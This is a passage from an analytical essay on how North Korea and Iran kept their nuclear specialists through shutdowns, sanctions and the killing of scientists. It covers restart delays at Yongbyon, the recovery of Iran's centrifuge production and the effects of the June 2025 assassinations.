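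North Korea had kept people who knew the design, but building a reactor also requires foundries, machine shops and their workers. It is unclear from Ri's account whether the factories had lost their skilled people, their machinery or their raw materials. The staff kept on at Yongbyon could not make up for any of these losses.

Hecker's judgement that the reactor was beyond saving has held up so far, although it has been challenged. Satellite images from April and May 2022 showed workers laying a pipe from the reactor to a pump house on the river, which Lewis and colleagues took as the first unambiguous sign that North Korea meant to finish the reactor. But a cooling pipe is not evidence of the concrete's condition, and in December 2025 *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) still described the reactor as abandoned.

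The table compares the delays at Yongbyon's facilities, counted from the expulsion of inspectors in December 2002 or April 2009.

| Facility | Condition when inspectors left | Work resumed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe reactor, first restart | Maintained, fresh fuel in store | January or February 2003 | 1 to 2 months |
| Reprocessing plant, first restart | Intact, used fuel waiting | Mid-January 2003 | About 1 month |
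| Fuel plant | One section badly corroded | About 2007 | About 4 years |
| 50 MW reactor | Unfinished, no maintenance | Not finished by December 2025 | Over 20 years |
| Reprocessing plant, second restart | Disablement partly reversed | 29 April 2009 | 15 days |
| 5 MWe reactor, second restart | Cooling tower destroyed | August 2013 | 52 months |

Braun and colleagues say that fuel production resumed in 2007, but even that date overstates the fuel plant's recovery. Hecker reported that the makeshift equipment for one chemical step was not in full operation when the site shut down that July.

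The state of the plant and the government's priorities explain most of the differences between these delays. North Korea seems to have kept its specialists in every case, so staff retention cannot explain much. It also means the table cannot show how much longer each restart would have taken without those specialists.

### From fuel rods to centrifuges

When Hecker inspected Building 4 of the fuel plant in February 2008, it held the removed lathes that had shaped the reactor's fuel rods. He returned in November 2010 and found about 2,000 centrifuges there. Inspectors had access to the building until April 2009, so North Korea had gutted and refitted it in about nineteen months.

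The speed of the work suggests that the centrifuge operators were an experienced team from elsewhere, not retrained fuel workers. Braun and colleagues consider it impossible to build such a plant from scratch in the time available. They infer that North Korea had been working on centrifuges for more than a decade and had already run at least 660 of them at a secret pilot plant. Some North Korean specialists had trained in Pakistan at the laboratory of A. Q. Khan, who led that country's centrifuge programme.

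Chemists could have moved between the two routes more easily. Both begin by purifying uranium concentrate and turning it into uranium tetrafluoride. For reactor fuel, staff reduce this compound to metal, while for centrifuges they add more fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride. A worker who could handle the corrosive chemicals in the old fuel plant would already have known part of the enrichment plant's chemistry. This is an inference from the process, and none of the published accounts of Hecker's visits mentions a fuel worker moving to the centrifuge hall.

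Hecker found staff moving from one kind of reactor to another. The engineer in charge of building the light-water reactor, whom he knew only as Yu, was the former chief engineer of the 5 MWe reactor and was due to run the new one too. None of Yu's designers had designed a reactor before, but he said experienced designers of the older type would mentor them. So the staff were passing on knowledge to a younger generation while the old reactor stood idle.

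That knowledge was of limited use for the new light-water reactor, which needed enriched uranium oxide fuel, different cladding and a strong pressure vessel. Work began in July 2010 with a target of 2012, which Hecker thought unreasonably optimistic. Based on dates given by Burkhard and Bridges, the reactor started operating in about October 2023, eleven years late. Inexperience was probably one cause of the delay, but Braun and colleagues also list problems with fuel, cladding and cooling water. The site had restarted its old reactor within three months in 2003, but it took thirteen years to build and start this unfamiliar one. Much of the difference is construction time, but the comparison also suggests that retained staff are most useful for the machine they already know.

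### Ri Hong Sop

Ri is the Yongbyon manager whose career outsiders can follow best. He was director of the site when Hecker first visited in January 2004, and he warned Hecker then that another freeze would force all his people, himself included, to look for new jobs. By February 2008, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, he had retired from the post and was a counsellor to the General Department of Atomic Energy. He still met Hecker that month to discuss the disablement and what the staff might do afterwards.

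By 2017 Ri, who had managed plutonium production, was head of North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Institute. Lewis and colleagues reproduce a photograph from that year of him briefing the country's leader, Kim Jong Un. The government had kept him in the nuclear programme through the second shutdown, a change of leader and the switch towards uranium.

Ri's career shows that North Korea could keep an experienced manager for at least thirteen years and use him in a related field. But a state will take more trouble to keep a senior official than a welder or a hot-cell technician. There is a little evidence of continuity at lower ranks. Li Yong Ho, head of the safeguards section, which dealt with inspections, met Hecker in 2004 and 2008. Braun and colleagues mention a section head of the same name, spelled Ri Yong-ho, at the site in 2010. But he was also a manager, and nothing comparable is known about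 the shift crews.

Some reactor specialists may also have worked abroad. Hecker thought it "highly likely" that North Korean personnel had helped Syria build the gas-graphite reactor that Israel destroyed in September 2007. Their names and previous jobs are not public, but if they came from Yongbyon, the Syrian project would have kept their construction skills in use while North Korea's larger reactors decayed.

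### Yongbyon in 2026

Both reactors were probably running in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). The 5 MWe reactor was in its seventh operating cycle, and the light-water reactor had been running since April. North Korea had also just extended its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that a second plant at the site has room for up to 28 cascades, compared with the six that Hecker saw in 2010. Braun and colleagues suspected in 2016 that North Korea would prioritise uranium, and the new buildings suggest that it has, without giving up plutonium.

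The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images. Open Nuclear Network (2026), a group that studies nuclear risks, notes that the condition of the equipment and how staff maintain it are poorly documented outside the country. Outsiders know even less about the staff. The designers whom Hecker heard about in 2010 are now in their late fifties or sixties, and the engineers who mentored them must be older. The 5 MWe reactor has kept running as they aged, so younger operators have presumably learned the work, but no outsider has met them.

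## How Iran kept its weapons scientists and centrifuge makers

While North Korea's reactor staff worked at a single site, Iran had two nuclear workforces with different employers, and its government used different methods to retain each.

The weapons scientists belonged to the Amad Plan, a secret programme that ran from 1999 to 2003 and aimed to build five nuclear warheads and prepare an underground test. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh led it and its successor bodies, the latest of which is SPND, the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research. The centrifuge makers and operators worked for the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI), which ran the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow under international inspection.

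The weapons scientists and centrifuge makers overlapped a little. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a physicist in the Amad Plan, headed the AEOI from 2011 to 2013. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Amad Plan was also developing its own centrifuges, though these appeared similar to a model the AEOI already had. But most of the staff did different jobs. After 2003, the government gave up much of the Amad Plan's infrastructure but kept its people. It kept the centrifuge plants, and their staff continued working at a reduced scale under the 2015 deal.

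### The meetings of 2003

Much of the evidence that Iran deliberately kept its weapons scientists comes from documents that Israeli agents took from a warehouse in Tehran in early 2018. They took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, which Israel estimates is a fifth of the archive. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of the material that April. His government later gave full copies to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France, and showed selected documents to researchers and journalists.

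Iran denies that the archive is genuine and has called the idea that it would leave such papers in a warehouse "laughably absurd". Arnold and colleagues, a Harvard group whom Israeli officials briefed in January 2019, could not authenticate the documents. The group found the documents convincing because they were detailed and fitted the public record. But Israel chose what to show, and the group could not rule out that other parts of the archive contained evidence in Iran's favour.

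By the summer of 2003, American troops had taken Baghdad and IAEA inspectors were uncovering Iran's hidden enrichment work. *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by Albright, Heinonen and Stricker, describes eight meetings that August and September of the technical committee of Project 110, the part of the Amad Plan responsible for the warhead. The committee discussed new instructions from the defence minister. Abbasi-Davani urged his colleagues to separate "overt" from "covert" activities. Another member defined overt activities as "those that could be explained as part of something else". A third said neutron research did not qualify because they had no innocent explanation for it. The planners also postponed work that would leave radioactive traces.

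The committee also discussed staff. One speaker insisted that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease", and that each sub-project would supervise both its open and its secret work. The speaker's identity is uncertain, as the minutes apparently gave only a first name. Albright and colleagues name Mohammed-Mehdi Hadavi, a defence ministry official. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, a later study also from the Institute for Science and International Security, names Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist who ran the project's test diagnostics.

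The later study also quotes Tehranchi, who wanted the team to document all its past work, and Masoud Alimohammadi, another physicist, who agreed and added, "We should not lose quality staff". So the committee planned to keep both the records and the people who could interpret them, whereas the United States had kept few records of Fogbank and few people who could interpret them.

There is some evidence that Iran carried out the intentions recorded in the minutes. In a 2011 report quoted by Albright and colleagues, the IAEA said, based on information from member states, that Amad Plan staff stayed in place to write up their projects after the order to halt the plan in late 2003. Iran cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces only afterwards. Between late 2003 and mid-2004 it also razed about half a dozen buildings in north Tehran that had housed an earlier stage of the weapons programme,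 and scraped the ground beneath them.

### Universities as employers

The government now had experts in warhead physics but no official warhead programme to employ them. The 2003 plan proposed creating two university centres, an Institute for Applied Physics and a centre for research on shock and explosions, and using an existing centre at Malek Ashtar University in Tehran. The new centres would officially have no link to Project 110, but their supervisor had to be acceptable to the project's head.

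A university post gave a weapons scientist a salary, a laboratory, students and an innocent reason to stay in the field. Akbar Motalebizadeh and Saeed Borji, two explosives specialists from the Amad Plan, published a paper in 2009 on making tiny diamonds by detonation. Abbasi-Davani published on producing and detecting neutrons and supervised many theses. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that he and his former colleagues were training people whom the secret programme could recruit when needed.

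Two documents show this recruitment more directly. In a 2007 plan obtained by *The Times* of London, a "neutron group" proposed an agreement with Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran but reserved the sensitive tasks for trusted insiders. The group wrote that the best way to find staff was to hire "individuals who were involved in the relevant calculation projects in the past". This suggests that some former Amad specialists were no longer on the project in 2007, but that its managers still knew who they were and expected to be able to hire them. A 2016 memorandum between the Institute of Applied Physics and a branch of Islamic Azad University covered joint research and the recruitment of postgraduates. The institute had the same street address and telephone number as SPND.

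This arrangement probably preserved some skills better than others. A physicist who teaches and publishes keeps practising calculation and measurement, but a machinist who had been preparing to shape uranium parts would have had no comparable work at a university. The 2015 nuclear deal, the JCPOA, further narrowed the scientists' legal work by barring Iran from running computer models of nuclear explosive devices and from developing neutron sources driven by explosives. It allowed some related explosives and diagnostic work, but only for non-nuclear purposes and with the approval of the commission that oversaw the deal.

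### How much of the Amad team stayed

Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that about 70 per cent of the Amad Plan's staff had moved to SPND. The officials did not take this figure from the archive, and they published neither names nor a method. The figure is the only public estimate of how many weapons scientists Iran kept.

The careers of eleven senior scientists whom Israel killed in June 2025 are consistent with Iran having kept its weapons scientists. The Institute for Science and International Security identified nine of them as former Amad staff. All eleven had links to SPND, and ten held university posts. But Israel presumably chose them because of these careers, so they are not evidence about the people who left. Iran had kept a group of leaders for more than twenty years, but the eleven had an average age of 60, and many were close to retirement.

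The management also stayed much the same. In December 2005 Fakhrizadeh was writing to the heads of twelve departments in the body that had replaced the Amad Plan, which suggests that whole teams as well as individuals had survived the reorganisation.

Analysts disagree about what these people did after 2003. US intelligence judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Albright and colleagues call this a mistake and see no evidence that the programme ever fully stopped. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that some activities had continued after 2003, but it had no credible evidence of any after 2009. The archive's documents largely end in the mid-2000s, so they cannot resolve the disagreement about later years. Iran could have kept the staff on under any of these accounts.

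It is hard to say how much time Iran would have saved by keeping its weapons scientists, because it is not known to have restarted the full warhead programme. According to Israel's reading of Iran's nuclear archive, the Amad Plan had a finished design in 2003 and was preparing to manufacture warheads, but Iran had hardly any centrifuges running. Making bomb material was therefore the slowest step, and even a complete team of warhead designers would have had to wait for it.

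### What centrifuge workers know

The centrifuge workforce, whose skills are closer to manufacturing than to physics, would have produced that material. In longer machines, a flexible joint called a bellows connects sections of the rotor and lets them bend slightly as they speed up. Voûte and Lincy (2021) stress in *Beyond the IR-1* that makers must finish each rotating part with extreme precision, because a centrifuge at full speed has to keep spinning and can tear itself apart.

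Other workers balance the rotors and assemble the machines. Iran once lost many centrifuges at this stage through careless handling. The cascade crews then have to maintain a vacuum, find leaks, control the flow of a corrosive gas through well over a hundred linked machines, and replace those that fail. Procedures can cover much of this, but a crew that has run a cascade for years has probably seen most of its faults.

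Iran's early designs show that a lack of skill can delay engineers who already have the drawings. A. Q. Khan's network supplied Iran with designs and components for a second-generation centrifuge in the mid-1990s. In 2004 an AEOI contractor told the IAEA that he had simplified the design to a shorter, single-rotor machine because Iranian workshops could not make the original. By 2009, more than a decade after receiving the designs, Iran was testing the IR-2m, which has two rotors and a bellows. Its workers had become more skilled by then, but Iran had also been buying better materials and machine tools abroad, and nobody has separated the two effects.

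The oldest model, the IR-1, also took years. Iran first tested a centrifuge successfully in the late 1990s but completed its first full cascade, of 164 machines, only in March 2006. It then needed about twenty months to bring eighteen cascades into production. Part of the delay before the first cascade was due to a voluntary suspension of enrichment, which Iran announced in October 2003.

### What the 2015 deal let them do

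The 2015 deal treated operators, researchers and component makers quite differently.

Operators had the most work. They kept 5,060 IR-1s enriching uranium at Natanz and replaced broken machines with identical ones from storage. The IAEA's quarterly report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2021) lists 97 such replacements at Natanz in roughly three months. The deal banned uranium at Fordow for 15 years but left 1,044 IR-1s in place there. Some were to keep spinning empty for a time, and Iranian and Russian staff were to convert others for separating non-radioactive isotopes.

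Researchers could test newer centrifuge models in small numbers. For ten years they could run uranium through four types, the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, and spin one or two machines of each of several other types without uranium. They could link up to ten IR-4s in a cascade. After eight and a half years they could test up to thirty IR-6s and thirty IR-8s. They had to mix the enriched and depleted gas from their test cascades back together, so the experiments produced data and experience but no stock of enriched uranium. University staff could simulate new designs on computers, but needed approval before anyone built a prototype for testing.

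Component makers had much less to do. Iran could make new IR-1s only if its stored stock fell to 500. About 12,000 were in storage, and at the rate of 97 failures a quarter, the stock would have taken nearly thirty years to fall that far. The rules for newer machines were almost as strict. Apart from what the permitted tests required, Iran could not make IR-6s or IR-8s for the first eight years. It could then make up to 200 of each a year, but until year ten it had to make them without rotors, the part that takes the most skill to make.

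For 20 years the IAEA would also count every rotor tube and bellows and monitor the machines used to make them. The JCPOA has no corresponding rule for the people who operated those machines.

These limits might eventually have eroded the makers' skill, but they did not last long enough to show whether they would. Iran began to abandon the deal in May 2019, less than three and a half years after it took effect. The makers had also been working before then. Voûte and Lincy note that the IAEA reported carbon fibre in Iran's centrifuge production from June 2017. In July 2018, only two months after the United States left the deal, Iran announced that it had completed a new rotor factory, so construction had almost certainly begun before the US withdrawal.

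### From the US withdrawal to 20 per cent

Iran expanded enrichment in steps. The dates below come from IAEA reports and from Voûte and Lincy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May 2018 | The United States announces that it will leave the deal |
| 8 May 2019 | Iran orders a stop to some of its commitments |
| 8 July 2019 | Inspectors confirm enrichment above the 3.67 per cent limit |
| November 2019 | Iran resumes enrichment at Fordow |
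| January 2020 | Iran declares an end to all operational limits and uses all 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow |
| November 2020 | Iran starts its first production cascade of IR-2ms at Natanz |
| 4 January 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow |
| 30 January 2021 | Iran starts a second production cascade of IR-2ms |
| 17 April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60 per cent at Natanz |

Political decisions set most of this timetable. Iran waited a year before it breached the nuclear deal, then moved in stages, with pauses that had no obvious technical cause. The 32 months between the American withdrawal and 20 per cent enrichment are therefore a poor measure of what the staff could do.

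Two shorter intervals are more informative. On 31 December 2020, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to enrich to 20 per cent at Fordow, as a new law required (IAEA's *Iran Begins Enriching Uranium to 20 Percent at Fordow* (2021)). Four days later, inspectors found that crews had linked the six cascades into three pairs and begun feeding them uranium enriched to as much as 5 per cent. Iran had enriched uranium to such levels before, and the 2015 deal had included rules for disposing of its earlier stock enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent.

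The other interval began on 2 December 2020, when Iran announced that it would install three more cascades of IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz. According to the IAEA, it was feeding uranium into the first of them on 30 January. Its technicians had therefore installed and started 174 advanced machines in 59 days. By 21 February they had installed another 174 and were working on the third cascade. In both cases they may have started preparing before Iran gave notice, which would make the true times longer.

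Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021) estimated in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that, as of February 2021, Iran would have needed 3.1 months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb.

According to the September edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the main plant at Natanz had thirty cascades of IR-1s, six of IR-2ms and two of IR-4s on 25 August. Iran planned eleven more but had not begun to install them.

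### The Karaj workshop

A workshop at the TESA complex in Karaj, near Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. On 23 June 2021, the workshop suffered what Iran called an Israeli sabotage attack. The IAEA had four cameras there. When inspectors saw them in September, one was destroyed and another badly damaged, and the destroyed camera's recordings were missing.

Production resumed in late August, about two months after the attack. *Iran Resumes Production Of Advanced Nuclear Program Parts, Diplomats Say* (Norman, 2021) reported in mid-November that the workshop had since made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. That is roughly one full cascade, at a rate of about two machines a day. Norman's sources said Iran had installed them at Fordow. The workshop started on a limited scale and then sped up, according to a summary of the article by BICOM, a British group that follows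 Israeli affairs.

These figures come from unnamed Western diplomats. An IAEA update records that Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop on 26 September, and the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that it did so twice more in October. The agency could not confirm that production had restarted. It could install new cameras there only after an agreement with Iran in December.

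In January 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would move production of rotor tubes and bellows to a new site in Isfahan, which a European diplomat described as "better protected" (The National's *Iran stops using nuclear site after attack, says UN watchdog* (2022)). The machines from Karaj went to Natanz, where they stayed under IAEA seal for a while. On 13 April Iran told the agency that the machines would start running there that day (The Media Line's *Iran Operating Centrifuge Parts Workshop at Natanz, IAEA Says*). Inspectors had cameras at the new workshop but no access to the recordings.

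In Iran's record, the recovery at Karaj comes closest to testing what a retained workforce can do after its plant is damaged. Production resumed in two months, which a crew learning to make rotors from scratch could hardly have managed. But the extent of the damage is unknown, and enough of the machine tools survived or were repaired for Iran to move them to Natanz the following spring. The quick recovery therefore shows only what experienced makers can do when much of their equipment is still usable.

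### Stored machines, intact halls and permitted research

At least three things other than retaining skilled staff could explain Iran's expansion after 2019. The deal left thousands of finished centrifuges in storage. It left the enrichment halls standing, with much of their piping in place or in storage. It also allowed research, which might have produced better machines regardless of who worked on them.

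The number of centrifuges Iran installed helps distinguish between these explanations. If Iran was only taking machines out of storage, it would not have installed more of any model than it had stored.

| Model | Kept under the deal | Installed for enrichment by August 2021 | Minimum newly made |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | About 18,000, in place or stored | About 6,100 | None |
| IR-2m | About 1,000, stored | 1,044 | Few or none |
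| IR-4 | 164, stored | About 500 | About 340 |
| IR-6 | Small test cascades | 164 | Most of them |

Storage and intact halls almost completely explain how Iran brought its IR-1 centrifuges back into use. The machines that enriched uranium to 20 per cent at Fordow in January 2021 had never left the building. Iran needed people who could reconnect and run them, but not people who could make rotors.

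The IR-2m count is also close to the number in storage. The deal had barred Iran from testing this model with uranium but allowed such tests on the IR-4 and IR-6. If permitted research had been the main constraint, those two should have reached the production plant at Natanz first. Instead Iran began with the IR-2m, presumably because it already had about a thousand of them. Its technicians still had to install and run an advanced machine they had never used for production.

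Iran had to make at least 340 of its IR-4 centrifuges and most of its IR-6s, rather than take them from storage. Making them required experienced workers, materials and working machine tools. Research under the deal seems to have helped with the IR-6 too, because engineers would have found it harder to scale up as quickly as they did without years of work on the model. They tested it in small numbers until early 2020, when they linked 72 of them, and they had 135 in place by that June. In 2021 Iran used a cascade of 164 to enrich uranium to as much as 60 per cent.

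Iran relied more on its centrifuge makers as its stores of advanced machines ran out. In August 2021 it had about 1,700 advanced centrifuges installed for enrichment. Three years later it had nearly 10,600, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of August 2024 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2024). It added almost 250 a month on average, and nearly all of them must have been newly made. Iran had claimed in 2018 that its rotor factory could supply enough rotors for up to 60 IR-6s a day, or more than 20,000 a year, far more than it went on to install. A shortage of materials, a shortage of skilled makers or a decision to go slowly could each explain the gap.

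Permitted research and retained staff are hard to treat as competing explanations, because the research was one way Iran kept its specialists in practice. Unlike American nuclear testers after 1992, Iran's operators still had several thousand working centrifuges, and its researchers had new models to run. Natanz kept enriching uranium throughout the deal, so an active crew carried out the expansion there after 2019. The expansion is therefore weaker evidence about how well a workforce could restart after stopping completely.

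Voûte and Lincy argue that a new agreement could not reverse what Iran's engineers had learned, and that part of the increase in the country's nuclear capability would be permanent. Machines are certainly easier to remove than knowledge, but "permanent" is probably too strong for the centrifuge makers' manual skills, which would fade if they stopped making rotors for long enough. They would have had little rotor work before 2026 under the 2015 deal, but Iran left the deal seven years before then, so nobody could find out how much they would have forgotten.

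## Sanctions and killings aimed at Iran's experts

For almost twenty years, foreign governments tried to reduce the expertise Iran had kept. The UN Security Council and the United States sanctioned Iranian weapons scientists and managers of the enrichment programme, and Israel killed some specialists, almost all of them weapons scientists.

### Sanctions on people, training and materials

The Security Council passed Resolution 1737 in December 2006, after Iran refused to suspend enrichment, and Resolution 1747 three months later. Both had annexes naming people whose assets other states had to freeze. States also had to report when a listed person crossed their borders, and later resolutions turned this into a travel ban. The first annex included the head of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and an AEOI adviser in charge of making centrifuge valves. The second added Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi-Davani.

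A listed scientist could not easily visit a foreign laboratory, meet a supplier or keep money abroad, and foreign colleagues had a reason to avoid him. But he could keep working in Iran. Abbasi-Davani became head of the AEOI four years after the UN listed him. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the United States listed him in 2012, five other former or serving SPND officials in 2019 or soon after, and Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who ran an SPND explosives group, in May 2025. All seven were among the eleven senior scientists whom Israel killed the following month. None of them is known to have left the country or changed fields because of the sanctions.

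Putting experts on sanctions lists may even have helped Iran keep them, because an engineer who cannot travel or use a foreign bank has fewer alternatives to working for his own government. There is no evidence on how often this happened.

Resolution 1737 also called on states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranians in subjects that would help Iran enrich uranium or build missiles for nuclear weapons. Governments applied this unevenly. The Netherlands barred Iranians from certain master's courses in 2008, but its Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the ban was discriminatory. That year, the US Congress barred visas for Iranians who wanted to study for a career in nuclear science or in Iran's energy industry.

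These restrictions came too late to affect the weapons team. Three of the eleven scientists had earned doctorates in Moscow, in 1997, 1998 and 2004, and most of the others had studied in Iran. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons expert, lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002 and taught Saeed Borji to make detonators. By the time the UN acted, Iran had professors who could teach the next generation at home. A ban on foreign courses had even less effect on rotor makers, who learn mostly in the workshop.

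Limits on materials affected the workshops more directly. Advanced rotors need carbon fibre or a very strong steel, and a cascade needs vacuum pumps, valves and pressure gauges. Resolution 1737 barred states from supplying such goods for enrichment. Without these goods, engineers cannot build the machines and workshop staff cannot practise on them.

There is some evidence that this slowed Iran down. A UN panel monitoring the sanctions concluded in 2011 that they were limiting Iran's purchases and so delaying its programme. Before the 2015 deal, Iran had installed far fewer of its better IR-2m centrifuges than of the basic IR-1. A shortage of steel and carbon fibre could explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of making the IR-2m's bellows or a political decision to expand slowly.

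### Parts made at home

Sanctions can also increase skill, because a country that cannot import a part has to learn to make it. Iran was already making some centrifuge valves when the UN put the man in charge of the work on its sanctions list. In 2011 Iran's defence ministry opened a carbon-fibre plant and said that sanctions had made the material a bottleneck for its weapons. It is unclear whether the plant's first output was strong enough for centrifuges.

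Iran's later output is clearer evidence. From 2021 to 2024, Iran made thousands of advanced centrifuges under heavy US sanctions, so by then restricted access to foreign goods was not enough to stop large-scale production. The shares of Iranian and smuggled material are not public.

Some of the scientists helped get around the restrictions. The Institute for Science and International Security links two of the eleven to foreign purchases and says Tehranchi, as president of Islamic Azad University, appears to have helped SPND buy equipment illicitly abroad. A technical expert is useful in such purchases because he can judge whether a substitute will work.

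The sanctions probably delayed Iran most while it still depended on imports. Trying to replace those imports eventually gave it suppliers and experienced makers it might not otherwise have had.

The UN lifted most of these measures in January 2016 under the nuclear deal. Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring them in August 2025, and the measures returned at the end of September. Russia and China do not accept that they are legally in force, which weakens them. Air strikes had also wrecked Iran's enrichment plants three months before the measures returned, so it is almost impossible to separate their effect from that of the strikes.

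### The killings of 2010 to 2020

The Institute for Science and International Security counts six scientists killed before June 2025. These are the five best-known cases:

| Date | Name | Work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Physicist and leader in the Amad Plan |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Neutron specialist and leader in the Amad Plan |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer, reportedly worked on detonator switches |
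| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Commercial manager at the Natanz enrichment plant |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of the Amad Plan and later SPND |

Ahmadi Roshan was the only one of the five from the enrichment programme, and his job was buying goods rather than building or running centrifuges.

Abbasi-Davani survived an attempt on his life in 2010, which PBS's *Strike on Iran* describes as widely attributed to Israel. The government made him head of the AEOI the next year. The weapons programme may have lost some of his time because of the attack, but he stayed in nuclear work.

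The Institute for Science and International Security, which argues that the later killings were effective, calls these earlier attacks disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term. Fakhrizadeh was the hardest to replace because he had led the weapons scientists for about twenty years, but SPND continued under other leaders.

### Who died in June 2025

Israel opened the war of June 2025 by killing nine scientists in one night. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) called them "significant knowledge centers" with decades of experience in developing nuclear weapons. *The 9 Iranian Nuclear Scientists Israel Has Eliminated* (2025), from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), reports that all nine had worked in the Amad Plan. Israel killed more scientists over the following days, and the IDF's final list had eleven names.

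Other counts are higher. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told reporters that the strikes had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, according to CSIS. The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 people by adding eight names from Iranian media to the IDF's eleven. It found no evidence linking any of the eight to SPND or the Amad Plan, though it had little information about these people.

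The eight were a very mixed group:

- One was an antenna specialist, and another was a chemical engineer who worked on turbine blades.
- Majid Tajan Jari, an artificial intelligence researcher, died after an explosion in a building opposite his home. He may not have been a target.
- Tahereh Taheri was married to one of the eleven, who was apparently the intended target.
- Sources disagree about whether a man named Zakerian or Zakarian was an engineer or a scholar of international relations.
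- Ali Bekai Karimi has nearly the same name as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi, who is on the IDF's list. The two entries could refer to one man, in which case the total would be 18.

The figure of 19 is therefore a count of people whom the IDF or Iranian media reported dead, not of weapons scientists. Zarka's 14 may be a better count of scientists, but CSIS does not name them. The eleven are the only ones about whom enough is public to judge what expertise Iran lost.

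Most of the eleven were Amad Plan veterans nearing retirement. The table shows their fields. Some had more than one.

| Field | Number of the eleven |
|---|---|
| Explosives and ways of setting them off | 6 |
| Neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction | 4 |
| Instruments for testing weapon components | 4 |
| Computer codes or simulations useful for weapons | At least 3 |
| Ballistic missiles | 3 |
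| Nuclear propulsion for submarines | 2 |
| Foreign procurement | 2 |
| Centrifuges, theory only | 2 |

The two with centrifuge work were Abdolhamid Minouchehr and Ahmadreza Zolfaghari, who wrote a paper together in 2011 on how well a centrifuge separates isotopes, which a physicist can calculate at a desk. No one on the list of 19 is known to have made a rotor or run a cascade. The closest to such work is Sayed Isar Tabatabai Ghomsheh, one of the eight, who published on heating uranium hexafluoride to feed it into centrifuges.

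Iran did lose Abbasi-Davani and Amir Hossein Feghhi, a deputy head of the AEOI, who had both managed the organisation that makes and runs the centrifuges. But Israel attacked the workplaces of the AEOI's centrifuge makers and operators instead of targeting them individually. Some may have died in those attacks, though there is no public count.

### Why the killings might work

The Institute for Science and International Security argues that the June 2025 killings were different in kind from the earlier ones. Six of the eleven people killed had been senior managers at SPND. The institute says that in a programme this secret, probably only a few people knew the latest developments and how the parts of the weapon were supposed to fit together. A specialist who knew only about detonators could not replace them.

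When attackers killed one scientist every year or so, his closest colleagues could take over his work. But in June 2025 Israel killed many of the colleagues as well. It killed both Borji and Akbar Motalebizadeh, who had worked together on explosives. It also killed Minouchehr, Zolfaghari and Feghhi. FDD, as quoted by the Institute, describes all three as among Iran's few experts on the explosive power of a nuclear bomb.

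Killings may also discourage recruits. During the war, Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons or did secret centrifuge work, and it offered rewards to informants. The United States has since offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran complained about this to the IAEA. A young physicist with a safe university job now has good reasons to refuse secret work. But Iran has honoured the dead as martyrs. Thousands attended the funerals, and *National Elites Day* (2026), from the Iranian state channel Press TV, pays tribute to scientists killed in both wars. Nobody outside Iran knows whether recruitment has fallen.

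Israel also destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive in a Tehran basement, apparently at SPND's headquarters, and many of the workshops and laboratories where the weapons scientists had worked. The Fogbank case showed how slow relearning can be when an organisation has lost both its experts and most of its records. Relearning could be similarly slow in Iran, but only if no other copies of the archive exist. A programme that planned in 2003 to document all its work may well have made some.

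David Albright, who runs the Institute, told Reuters that the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He accepted that bombing cannot wipe out knowledge but said that "know-how certainly can be destroyed" (*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, carried by the Miami Herald). CSIS similarly thinks that the loss of skilled people could matter as much as the loss of buildings.

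The argument is plausible for warhead design, where experience is rare and hard to check without a test. It is weaker as a claim that the loss is permanent. Eight of the eleven were about 59 or older, so Iran would have had to replace most of them within a decade anyway, but the killings cut short the time they had to prepare their successors.

### Successors and political backlash

Agahi (2026) argues in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that killing scientists may slow the work for a time but doesn't destroy the system that trained them or what they have already taught others. Iran's weapons scientists had been teaching at universities for more than twenty years. Tehranchi alone supervised dozens of postgraduate theses.

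Iranian officials made the same point after the June killings. One said that hundreds of nuclear scientists could replace the dead. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five professors, said that others could fill their places but that "restoring it will take time". His version is more credible because he had no obvious reason to admit that the killings had left a gap.

The successors probably have only some of the skills. Students could learn neutron physics and simulation from these professors in ordinary courses, but not how the parts of a warhead fit together, because the programme reserved that work for trusted insiders. Iran therefore has many people who could join a weapons team, but perhaps few who could lead one.

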